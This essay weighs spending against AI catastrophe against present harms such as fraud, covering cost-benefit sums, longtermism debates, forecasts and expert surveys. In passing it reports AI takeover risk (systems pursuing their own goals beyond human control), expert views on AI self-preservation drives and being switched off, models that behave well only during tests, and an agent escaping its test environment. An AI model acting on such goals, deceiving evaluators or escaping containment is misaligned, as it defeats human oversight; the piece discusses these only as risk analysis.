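In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments should assess catastrophic risks with the cost-benefit analysis American agencies apply to road safety, rather than with the longtermist argument. They think following the longtermist argument would require too much of governments. If extinction would be an overwhelming loss, a government ought to cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies that could rebuild civilisation, and no democracy would keep such a government in power.

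Agencies estimate what people will pay to lower their own risk of death, often by comparing wages in dangerous and safe jobs. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation used this approach to value a life saved at $11.8 million for 2021, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

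Shulman and Thornley propose measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume these would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 180,000 American lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion at the lowest official value of a life. Discounting this by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans alive today.

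This calculation is of little help in judging spending on AI, which accounts for at most $10 billion of the total. Most of the rest would go on pandemics, where spending is easier to justify because the measures would pay for themselves even if they prevented only outbreaks like COVID-19. AI has caused no comparable disaster. At the same values, the AI spending would have to cut the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000, to be worth its cost.

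### How small a risk reduction would match a year of fraud

A simpler sum compares catastrophe with fraud directly. Suppose a programme cuts the chance of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points:

0.0001 × 8 billion people = 800,000 lives

At $10 million per life, that is worth $8 trillion. The same method can be run in reverse from $6.3 billion, the estimate of American losses to AI-related fraud in 2025 that allows for unreported cases:

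$6.3 billion ÷ $10 million = 630 lives

630 ÷ 8 billion = about 8 in 100 million

A cut of 8 in 100 million in the chance of extinction would therefore be worth as much as preventing the whole year's losses. The result depends on these assumptions:

- The catastrophe kills everyone, and they would otherwise have lived out normal lives.
- Every life is worth $10 million, a value that reflects what Americans can afford to pay.
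- A small risk to billions of people at once is as bad as the same number of expected deaths spread over separate accidents.
- The $6.3 billion is accurate, AI caused all of it, and the thieves' gains don't count as a benefit.
- Fraud costs its victims only money, not health or peace of mind.
- A life saved later is worth as much as money saved now.
- The programme really lowers the risk, instead of postponing it or making something else worse.

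The calculation also compares American losses with lives worldwide. Counting only the 330 million Americans raises the threshold to about 2 in a million. Most other changes have a similarly limited effect. If distress made fraud ten times as harmful, for example, the original threshold would rise only to 8 in 10 million. The last assumption matters most, because a programme that doesn't lower the risk is worth nothing however many lives are at stake.

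### What the next dollar achieves

Nobody can buy the end of fraud or of extinction risk, so comparing the two whole problems doesn't tell a government where to put its next dollar. People who study charitable priorities often divide that question into three parts:

good done per extra dollar = scale × tractability × neglectedness

Scale is the good done by solving 1% of a problem. Tractability is the percentage of the problem solved when spending on it rises by 1%. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one extra dollar raises that spending, so it is higher for problems that receive less money.

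Suppose a bank could prevent $50 million of losses by spending $10 million on delaying suspicious payments. If a life is valued at $10 million, that is equivalent to saving five lives. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, spending the same $10 million on AI safety would cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 10 million, which saves 800 living people in expectation. The bank's project would do more good only if their estimate were more than 160 times too high. But spending the money on mosquito nets would save 2,500 people, so someone who accepts all these figures and cares only about the living should fund neither project.

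The case for AI safety depends heavily on how neglected the problem is. Greaves and MacAskill noted in 2021 that only one major foundation focused on it, spending less than $30 million a year. They were not sure their conclusion would hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the long-term future. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney likewise find that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism, not that society should invest very heavily in the long-term future. AI safety has attracted much more money since 2020, so an extra dollar may now achieve less.

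There is still reason to expect too little spending on preventing catastrophes, because a country that lowers the risk of extinction pays the full cost while most of the benefit goes to people in other countries. A bank that stops fraud, by contrast, protects its own customers. Shulman and Thornley suggest that countries share the cost of measures too expensive for any one of them. Some present harms are neglected too, and researchers could learn a great deal from a modest grant to study how AI-made sexual images affect the people shown in them.

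### Probabilities without data

Bostrom anticipated Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that such estimates lack data. He treats a probability as a measure of how strongly a reasonable person should believe something given the available evidence. On this view, a cave is unsafe to enter if someone can't tell whether it contains a hungry lion, even if it turns out to be empty. He adds that an analysis that finds a minute risk may contain a mistake, and the chance of that can be much larger than the estimated risk.

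This is a good answer to anyone who is certain that the risk is negligible. It doesn't support any particular estimate, though, and arguments for a high risk can contain mistakes too.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly polls AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong records of prediction), asked in May and June 2026 how likely AI was to kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for two speeds of progress:

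| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The same panel's median expert expected people to report $46 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 after slow progress and $70 billion after rapid progress. At $10 million per life, the extra $24 billion equals 2,400 lives. Rapid progress also adds 0.92 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe by 2030, which amounts to at least 7 million expected deaths. Subtracting medians is crude, but even a large error would leave the expected harm from catastrophe far greater on these experts' figures.

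Some surveys define "catastrophic" much more loosely. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years. These outcomes include financial losses above $100 billion as well as more than a million deaths (University of Queensland, 2026). The Consumer Federation of America estimated losses from all American online crime at $148 billion in 2025, so a large enough rise in AI-assisted fraud could count as catastrophic even if it caused no deaths.

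### Tiny chances of vast stakes

Choosing the option with the highest expected value can lead to absurd decisions when the stakes are large enough. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks a man for his wallet and promises to use magic powers to save a trillion lives in return. The man is almost sure this is a lie. But however small a chance he gives the promise of being true, the stranger can promise to save more lives, until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Many people conclude that something is wrong with the rule, though philosophers have not agreed on a better one.

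Greaves and MacAskill concede that their argument may depend on how one treats very small probabilities. They try to reduce this dependence by using an estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, which leaves out space settlement and conscious machines. But on their figures, a $100 donation still has a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing a catastrophe.

This objection is weaker against the version that counts living people. Shulman and Thornley assume their measures have a 1-in-1,000 chance of preventing a global catastrophe, and governments routinely act on smaller risks. About 41,000 Americans die on the roads each year, so the average person's yearly risk is around 1 in 8,000. But road deaths are separate events, so a good safety law is almost certain to save somebody. Shulman and Thornley's measures would have a 99.9% chance of preventing no global catastrophe, although they might prevent smaller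 catastrophes. A government that wants to be confident of doing some good could reasonably prefer the road safety law.

Karri Heikkinen raises a related objection, that strong longtermism depends on adding up benefits across people. The cut in catastrophic risk that matched a year of fraud would lower each person's risk by 8 in 100 million, about the risk the average American faces on the roads every six hours. Someone who refuses to add up such small benefits can hold that no number of them outweighs one pensioner's loss of her life savings. But applied strictly, that view could also rule out many public health measures, which lower each person's risk only slightly.

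### Thorstad's criticism of the arithmetic

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that the largest longtermist figures assume humanity will be safe once it survives the present danger. Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives require it to last a billion years. If a similar danger returns every century, it probably won't. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10% in every century, the low end of the estimates for this century that Bostrom calls typical. The average number of further centuries that humanity survives after this one is then:

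0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9

At 10 billion lives per century, the future holds 90 billion lives. Cutting this century's risk by 1 in 100 million would save about 900 of them, not 100 million. For humanity to have a 1-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk per century would have to be at most about 1 in 540,000. Thorstad also objects to the assumption that the population will stay near the maximum the planet can support.

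Longtermists can reply that the danger may be temporary. People might learn to control AI and engineered diseases within a century or two and be much safer from then on. Greaves and MacAskill make a similar assumption when they argue that survival and extinction both tend to persist. They may be right, but this needs its own evidence, because the risk per century would have to fall by a factor of tens of thousands and stay that low. Thorstad's criticism does little to weaken Shulman and Thornley's case, which doesn't depend on later centuries.

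### Whether current work lowers the risk

High stakes don't show that any particular project helps. Greaves and MacAskill admit that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work, so their figure of 1% for $1 billion is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a vast number of worlds that fit what people know about this one, and claim that the measures they propose would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. That claim is plausible for the programme as a whole, but it is also a judgement.

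Some safety work may even hasten the danger. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, helped create the method of training models on people's ratings (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). The method taught chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but it also made them pleasant and useful enough to attract hundreds of millions of users, and with them the investment that pays for more powerful systems.

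Greaves and MacAskill argue that if no one yet knows which measures would reduce catastrophic risk, society could pay for research to find out, or save the money until someone does. To defeat their argument, a critic would have to be nearly certain that nothing will help, now or later. The argument supports research and small trials more than it supports spending billions at once. Saving the money also makes little sense if the danger is only a few years away.

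### How soon the danger could arrive

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Three months earlier, even the group member with the shortest timeline had given only a 50% chance that AI could replace the best AI researchers before 2029.

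Their main reason was an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI's contribution. METR would not have been surprised by a rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the conclusion.

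Christiano gave a similar warning in lectures in Toronto that week. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would have the power humans have now, and nobody could stop them. He put the chance at roughly even if development continues as fast as possible. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but he didn't equate takeover with extinction, so multiplying his probability by the world's 8 billion people would overstate the expected deaths.

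In an interview published the following week, Christiano put the risk of AI takeover over the next year closer to 10% than 1% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. He also wanted developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect them from theft, which would not serve OpenAI's commercial interests. His warning and the AI Futures forecast are not fully independent, because both cite METR's findings about Anthropic.

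A broader panel expected much slower progress. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI that beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert's date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039. The median superforecaster's date was 2047. Together, the experts' figures imply only about a 40% chance that the milestone arrives by 2050.

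The forecasts differ partly because they concern different events. An AI could transform AI research before it could do every office job cheaply, and it could take over without being on sale. But the AI Futures Project also sees a substantial chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually everything before 2028, a milestone at least as demanding as the panel's. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's estimate, so some members may have since changed their minds.

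Past forecasts suggest that the truth may lie between the two. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that over 18 months superforecasters underestimated progress most and AI experts underestimated it less. The panel's forecasts fit this pattern. Its members expected the longest software task that AI could complete 80% of the time to reach three to four hours by the end of 2026, but a model passed three hours before the survey closed in May. The AI Futures Project has instead overestimated progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted, an estimate they later revised to about 75%.

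Differing views on how fast AI will progress don't fully explain the disagreement about danger. Even assuming rapid progress, the median expert on the institute's panel gave only a 1% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2030. Christiano's 10% estimate for an AI takeover over a single year is far higher, although a takeover might kill fewer than a tenth of humanity.

Which harms to address first depends partly on when dangerous systems will arrive. If they are 25 years away, a government could spend the next five years mainly on fraud and abuse and still have time to prepare. If they arrive in 2027, a government that did this would run out of time to prepare.

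### The dispute over "long-term"

When Mittelstadt and Wachter criticised the focus on imagined long-term risks in 2023, "long-term" was a convenient way to distinguish extinction from present harms. People now use the word in two senses. Critics often mean that the danger is distant. Greaves and MacAskill mean that most of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe would go to people living more than a century from now, even if the catastrophe were close.

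Shulman and Thornley's argument isn't long-term in either sense, since they consider a single decade and most of the benefits they count go to people already alive. If Christiano is right, takeover is a near-term risk, while lasting inequality could take longer to appear. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to transform society over decades, can still reasonably call catastrophe distant. Calling a risk "long-term" therefore often assumes an answer to the question of timing, which forecasters dispute.

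### Why experts disagree

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind these differences by emailing 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference. Of the 111 who replied, about two-thirds were academics and 16% worked in industry. Only about ten were safety researchers, mostly from a Cambridge fellowship with which Field was affiliated. People with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply.

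Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Four of them show the main divisions:

| Statement, paraphrased | Share who agree | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far off to worry about | 42% | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| People overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 43% | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
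| We can always turn off AI that misbehaves | 35% | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

The answers formed two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, while others expected advanced systems to act as agents and develop drives such as self-preservation. At least a fifth of respondents must have agreed both that people overstate catastrophic risks and that researchers should be concerned about them, so the clusters were not complete opposites.

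Respondents who worried least also tended to know least about safety research. In the paper's table, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as survival. The abstract's figure, that only 21% had heard of it, doesn't fit the table. Field infers that safety researchers should explain their concepts better. That might help, but low concern could also explain the lack of knowledge, because people who find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it. The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with practical machine learning.

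## Whether attention to one kind of risk takes from the other

Critics of extinction warnings often say the warnings distract from the harm AI is already doing. This is an empirical claim, and limited attention alone doesn't make it true, because extinction warnings could take attention from subjects unrelated to AI or make people worry more about everything AI does. The largest experiment on the question found no consistent distraction among the public. The evidence about legislators, funders and newsrooms is weaker, but little of it supports the claim.

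### What alarming headlines did to people's opinions

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Most participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines. One group read that AI could cause a catastrophe, another read about its present harms, and a third read about its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style consistent across groups.

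The headlines about catastrophic risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how they differed from the control group's ratings.

| Rating of present harms | Scale | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
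|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (first) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests some results will look significant by chance. After correction for the number of tests, only the increase of 0.18 clearly passes the usual 5% threshold. The fall of 0.42 narrowly misses it, so the second experiment gave some support to the distraction claim. The third experiment, which had more participants, did not reproduce the fall. Its margin of error runs from about −0.2 to +0.4, which rules out a fall as large as 0.42 but not a small one.

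In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than a catastrophe, and that present harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally, but the scale stopped at 10, which left little room to express how much worse human extinction would be.

The main weakness of these ratings as a test of distraction is that participants can rate both kinds of risk highly, whereas a Senate committee has limited time to divide between them. The experiments also measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines, not after years of news coverage. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes was more careful than the paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

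Arvind Narayanan, who wants society to prepare for AI as a normal technology, responded to the study that he had been wrong to think attention to one kind of risk distracts from the other, and that he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought the claim had also proved wrong in policy, where campaigners on the two kinds of risk had often benefited from each other's work while refusing to cooperate.

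### Laws, grants and news coverage

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts the experiments as evidence against the idea that attention to one kind of risk distracts individuals from the other, but notes that they don't settle what happens to funding, regulation and political agendas. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make the technology's documented harms less visible.

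Extinction warnings became prominent in the spring of 2023, so that year provides an early test of the distraction claim. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, still covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Britain's AI Safety Summit in November fits the claim better. Three of its four sessions on risk covered subjects related to catastrophe, and the other covered democracy, civil rights and equality. The British government said that other international talks and national laws were better suited to addressing present harms.

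Work on present harms continued to receive funding after the warnings about catastrophic risk. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, or about $440,000 a year, compared with about $110,000 a year under a 2021 grant. In November ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for similar work. Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" were also more common after the warnings than in the months before. But interest in AI was growing in general after the release of ChatGPT, and present harms might have received even more money and attention without the warnings.

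Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, argue that concern about catastrophic risk distracts from present harms through money and personnel. They write for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates harms such as algorithmic discrimination. They note that the foundation Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research. Its fellowship programme placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. These facts show that people worried about catastrophe have money and access to politicians. To show distraction, Loi and colleagues would also need evidence that present harms received less attention or money, such as a bill on fraud that senators dropped or a grant that a foundation redirected.

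Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is still by far the largest funder of AI safety. According to *ai safety funder bulletin*, its main AI fund lists 184 grants for 2025 and 46 for part of 2026, and about 30 of its roughly 70 grant-making staff seem to focus on AI safety. But it supports about a dozen causes, so if its AI budget grows, the money may come from others, such as global health, rather than from groups that fight biased hiring software. Competition for people is harder to rule out, since a researcher who spends a year on loss of control can't spend that year auditing résumé screening.

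Enthusiasm for AI, like fear of catastrophe, could draw state politicians' attention away from present harms. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, analysed the reports of AI committees in 18 American states. The committees wrote more about AI's benefits than its risks, and often treated the risks briefly and vaguely. The total attention given to AI can also grow. According to figures cited in the paper, states had enacted one law related to AI by 2016 and more than 131 by 2024.

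News coverage has also concentrated on present harms. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to extract 47,731 negative effects of AI from English-language news articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Social harms came first of six categories, followed by legal harms and violations of rights. Existential risks came fifth, ahead of only environmental ones.

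The ranking combines almost three years of news, so it can't show whether editors ran fewer stories about bias in the weeks when extinction was prominent. Researchers could check this by comparing coverage of AI bias just before and after a major extinction warning. They would also need to track coverage of another technology's harms over the same weeks, to account for changes in the news unrelated to the warning.

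### Which messages move people to act

In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans sets of four short messages about AI in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. People had to choose the most and least compelling message in each set. Each person judged 15 sets, drawn at random from 18 messages on six themes. The researchers wanted to find messages that would lead people to act, for example by signing a petition.

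Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction did worst overall. Extinction ranked last or second-last in most groups but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, so the claim in the paper's abstract that it was the weakest theme "across all demographics" is wrong.

The test measured how persuasive the messages seemed compared with one another, so one theme had to come last even if every message worked well. It also didn't require anyone to act on a message, for example by signing a petition. With only three messages per theme, a single poor one could change the result. The mental health theme scored badly mainly because of one message about an AI therapist, and without that message the theme's average was neutral.

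Trippenbach and colleagues, campaigners who take the risk of extinction seriously, conclude that people like them should talk to the public about jobs and children. They expect this to make AI a more important political issue and create demand for rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. If they are right, attention to present harms helps efforts to prevent catastrophe rather than competing with them. But voters angry about lost jobs may ask for retraining or a tax on automation, and neither would make an advanced system easier to control.

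In a survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, unemployment and other problems. Campaigners on either kind of AI risk could therefore gain more attention by drawing it from other subjects than from each other.

### Proposals that reject the choice

Some people who fear extinction make the opposite complaint, that work on smaller harms draws talent and money away from theirs. Several researchers think both sides are wrong to see the two kinds of work as competing. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argued that policies and partnerships formed around current problems could strongly affect how society handles advanced AI. They also argued that people working on current problems could use long-term forecasts and contingency plans.

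Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, blamed part of the quarrel on vocabulary. They found that "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four separate questions:

- *Capabilities:* does the problem come from today's AI or from much more advanced systems?
- *Impacts:* would its effects come soon or far in the future?
- *Certainty:* how well do people understand it?
- *Extremity:* how large could it be?

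A hiring model built with today's AI could shut a group out of good jobs for decades, yet neither researchers who focus on near-term risks nor those who focus on long-term risks have an obvious reason to study it. Prunkl and Whittlestone warn that researchers neglect such cases when they sort all risks into these two categories. They also describe an argument in which Oren Etzioni cited a survey showing that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Nick Bostrom's case for concern had never depended on it arriving soon.

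Clearer terms can resolve a misunderstanding like that one, but they don't settle how to divide a budget between the two kinds of risk. Prunkl and Whittlestone accept that the most extreme problems are often the least certain, and that this tension may be the main source of division between the two groups.

Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, propose handling the conflict the way companies handle risk. A chemical manufacturer may face spills this year and the collapse of its business model in thirty years. Competent managers plan for both, matching the effort to the likelihood and size of each. They can reduce a risk, pass it to someone else, stop the activity that causes it, or knowingly accept it. Sætra and Danaher tentatively chart extinction as unlikely with a very high impact, and bias as nearly certain with a lower one.

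This method gives people who disagree a common format, but they still have to estimate the likelihood of extinction, which is what they disagree about most. Sætra and Danaher also expect some critics to refuse to use the method, because those critics see the choice of which risks to list as political. Emily Bender, for example, has said that people focused on extinction are not "natural allies" of those working on present harms.

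Loi and colleagues object instead that cooperation fails when one side multiplies a small probability by countless future lives, because no present harm can outweigh the result. This is a fair criticism of the largest longtermist calculations, but it applies much less to Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit version, which mostly counts people alive today.

*Bridging the gap*, by Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, borrows from law the idea of an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people support the same measure for different reasons. One official might want outside experts to test a model because it could discriminate, and another because it could help someone build a weapon. Both can vote for a law requiring these tests without settling which danger is greater, although the disagreement may return when someone has to decide what to test first.

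### How ordinary harms could add up to a catastrophe

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) questions whether documented harms and catastrophic risk are separate. Most accounts of AI catastrophe describe a decisive event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. Kasirzadeh argues that catastrophe could also be accumulative, with many smaller harms gradually weakening economies, governments and public trust until a shock that society could once have survived causes a collapse it can't recover from. Climate change works similarly, as many small sources of emissions add up to a large effect.

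The paper illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have made people doubt everything they see, and surveillance has weakened democracy. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments that no longer trust one another fail to respond together. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

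One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, citing how COVID-19 grew from a local outbreak and disrupted economies everywhere. This supports the claim that a crisis would spread, but not that it would be permanent. Economies recovered from the pandemic, and people might also rebuild after the blackouts.

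The scenario also depends on an attack on three continents' power grids, which would be a disaster even in a healthy society. It therefore makes a better case that ordinary harms would worsen a catastrophe than that they would cause one. Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate how likely any of this is, and calls for simulations to test the idea.

If the argument is right, some but not all work on present harms also reduces catastrophic risk. Mass surveillance, fakes that destroy trust and extreme inequality are directly part of the scenario. A romance scam can ruin a pensioner, but such scams would contribute to the scenario only if they became common enough to make people distrust banks and strangers generally. A government that adopted this reasoning would give priority to preventing the harms most dangerous to institutions, which may not be the ones that hurt their victims most.

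Kasirzadeh recommends separate bodies that monitor particular sectors and share warnings, much as financial regulators watch for risks that could spread between banks. Central oversight of the most advanced AI would continue alongside them.

### Measures that help with both, and measures that compete

| Measure | Use against present harms | Use against catastrophic risk | What the two compete for |
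|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring for misuse | Finds scam networks | Finds people seeking help with weapons | Investigators' time |
| Incident reporting | Shows which harms are spreading | Shows early failures of control | Where the law sets the threshold |
| Outside testing | Measures bias and help with fraud | Measures dangerous abilities | Testers' time and access to models |
| Compensation for fraud victims | Direct | None | Money |
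| Research on models that behave well only during tests | Slight | Direct | Money and researchers |

Monitoring can detect both kinds of misuse, but a company may still have to choose which cases its staff examine. Suppose its software flags 2,000 possible scammers and 20 possible weapon-makers a week, and its staff can examine 500 accounts. If every account takes the same time, examining all 20 weapons cases first uses only 4% of the staff's capacity. If each weapons case takes 25 times as long as a scam case, the 20 weapons cases use all of that capacity and nobody examines the scammers. Monitoring can also worsen a present harm, the loss of privacy, because a company that searches for patterns across conversations has to store them, and stored conversations can leak.

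Incident reporting helps with both everyday misuse and catastrophic risk only if the law covers both. California's SB 53 is meant for catastrophes and would cover almost no scams. If a law required a report for every scam, officials could receive so many that they overlook a report of an AI agent escaping its test environment. Separate reporting channels would avoid this, but each would need its own staff.

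Outside testing for documented harms and for catastrophic risk can share institutions and access to models, though not always expertise. Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute measured how much models help fraudsters, and the institute also tests whether models could help with biological and chemical weapons. A biologist who can assess the weapons risks may know little about romance scams.

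The European Union's 2026 changes to its AI Act seem at first to show concern about catastrophe distracting from present harms. Lawmakers postponed the rules for hiring software and other high-risk uses, but they did not postpone the duties of companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale dangers. Job applicants will therefore wait longer for protection from biased software than the public will for protection from large-scale dangers.

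But the rules were delayed because the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready and businesses had complained about the burden. Fear of extinction gave lawmakers no reason to delay rules for employers. European lawmakers were also still acting on present harms, and their ban on AI undressing tools took effect the same year.

The two kinds of risk are more likely to compete for attention inside the EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, says the office has a mandate to enforce safety standards on harmful persuasion by AI but lacks the capacity. Non-profit groups have been helping the office, and Founders Pledge was seeking donations for them, which gives it a reason to stress the shortage. Unless the office hires more people, its managers will have to choose between their new work on very large online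 platforms and testing whether the latest models can hack.
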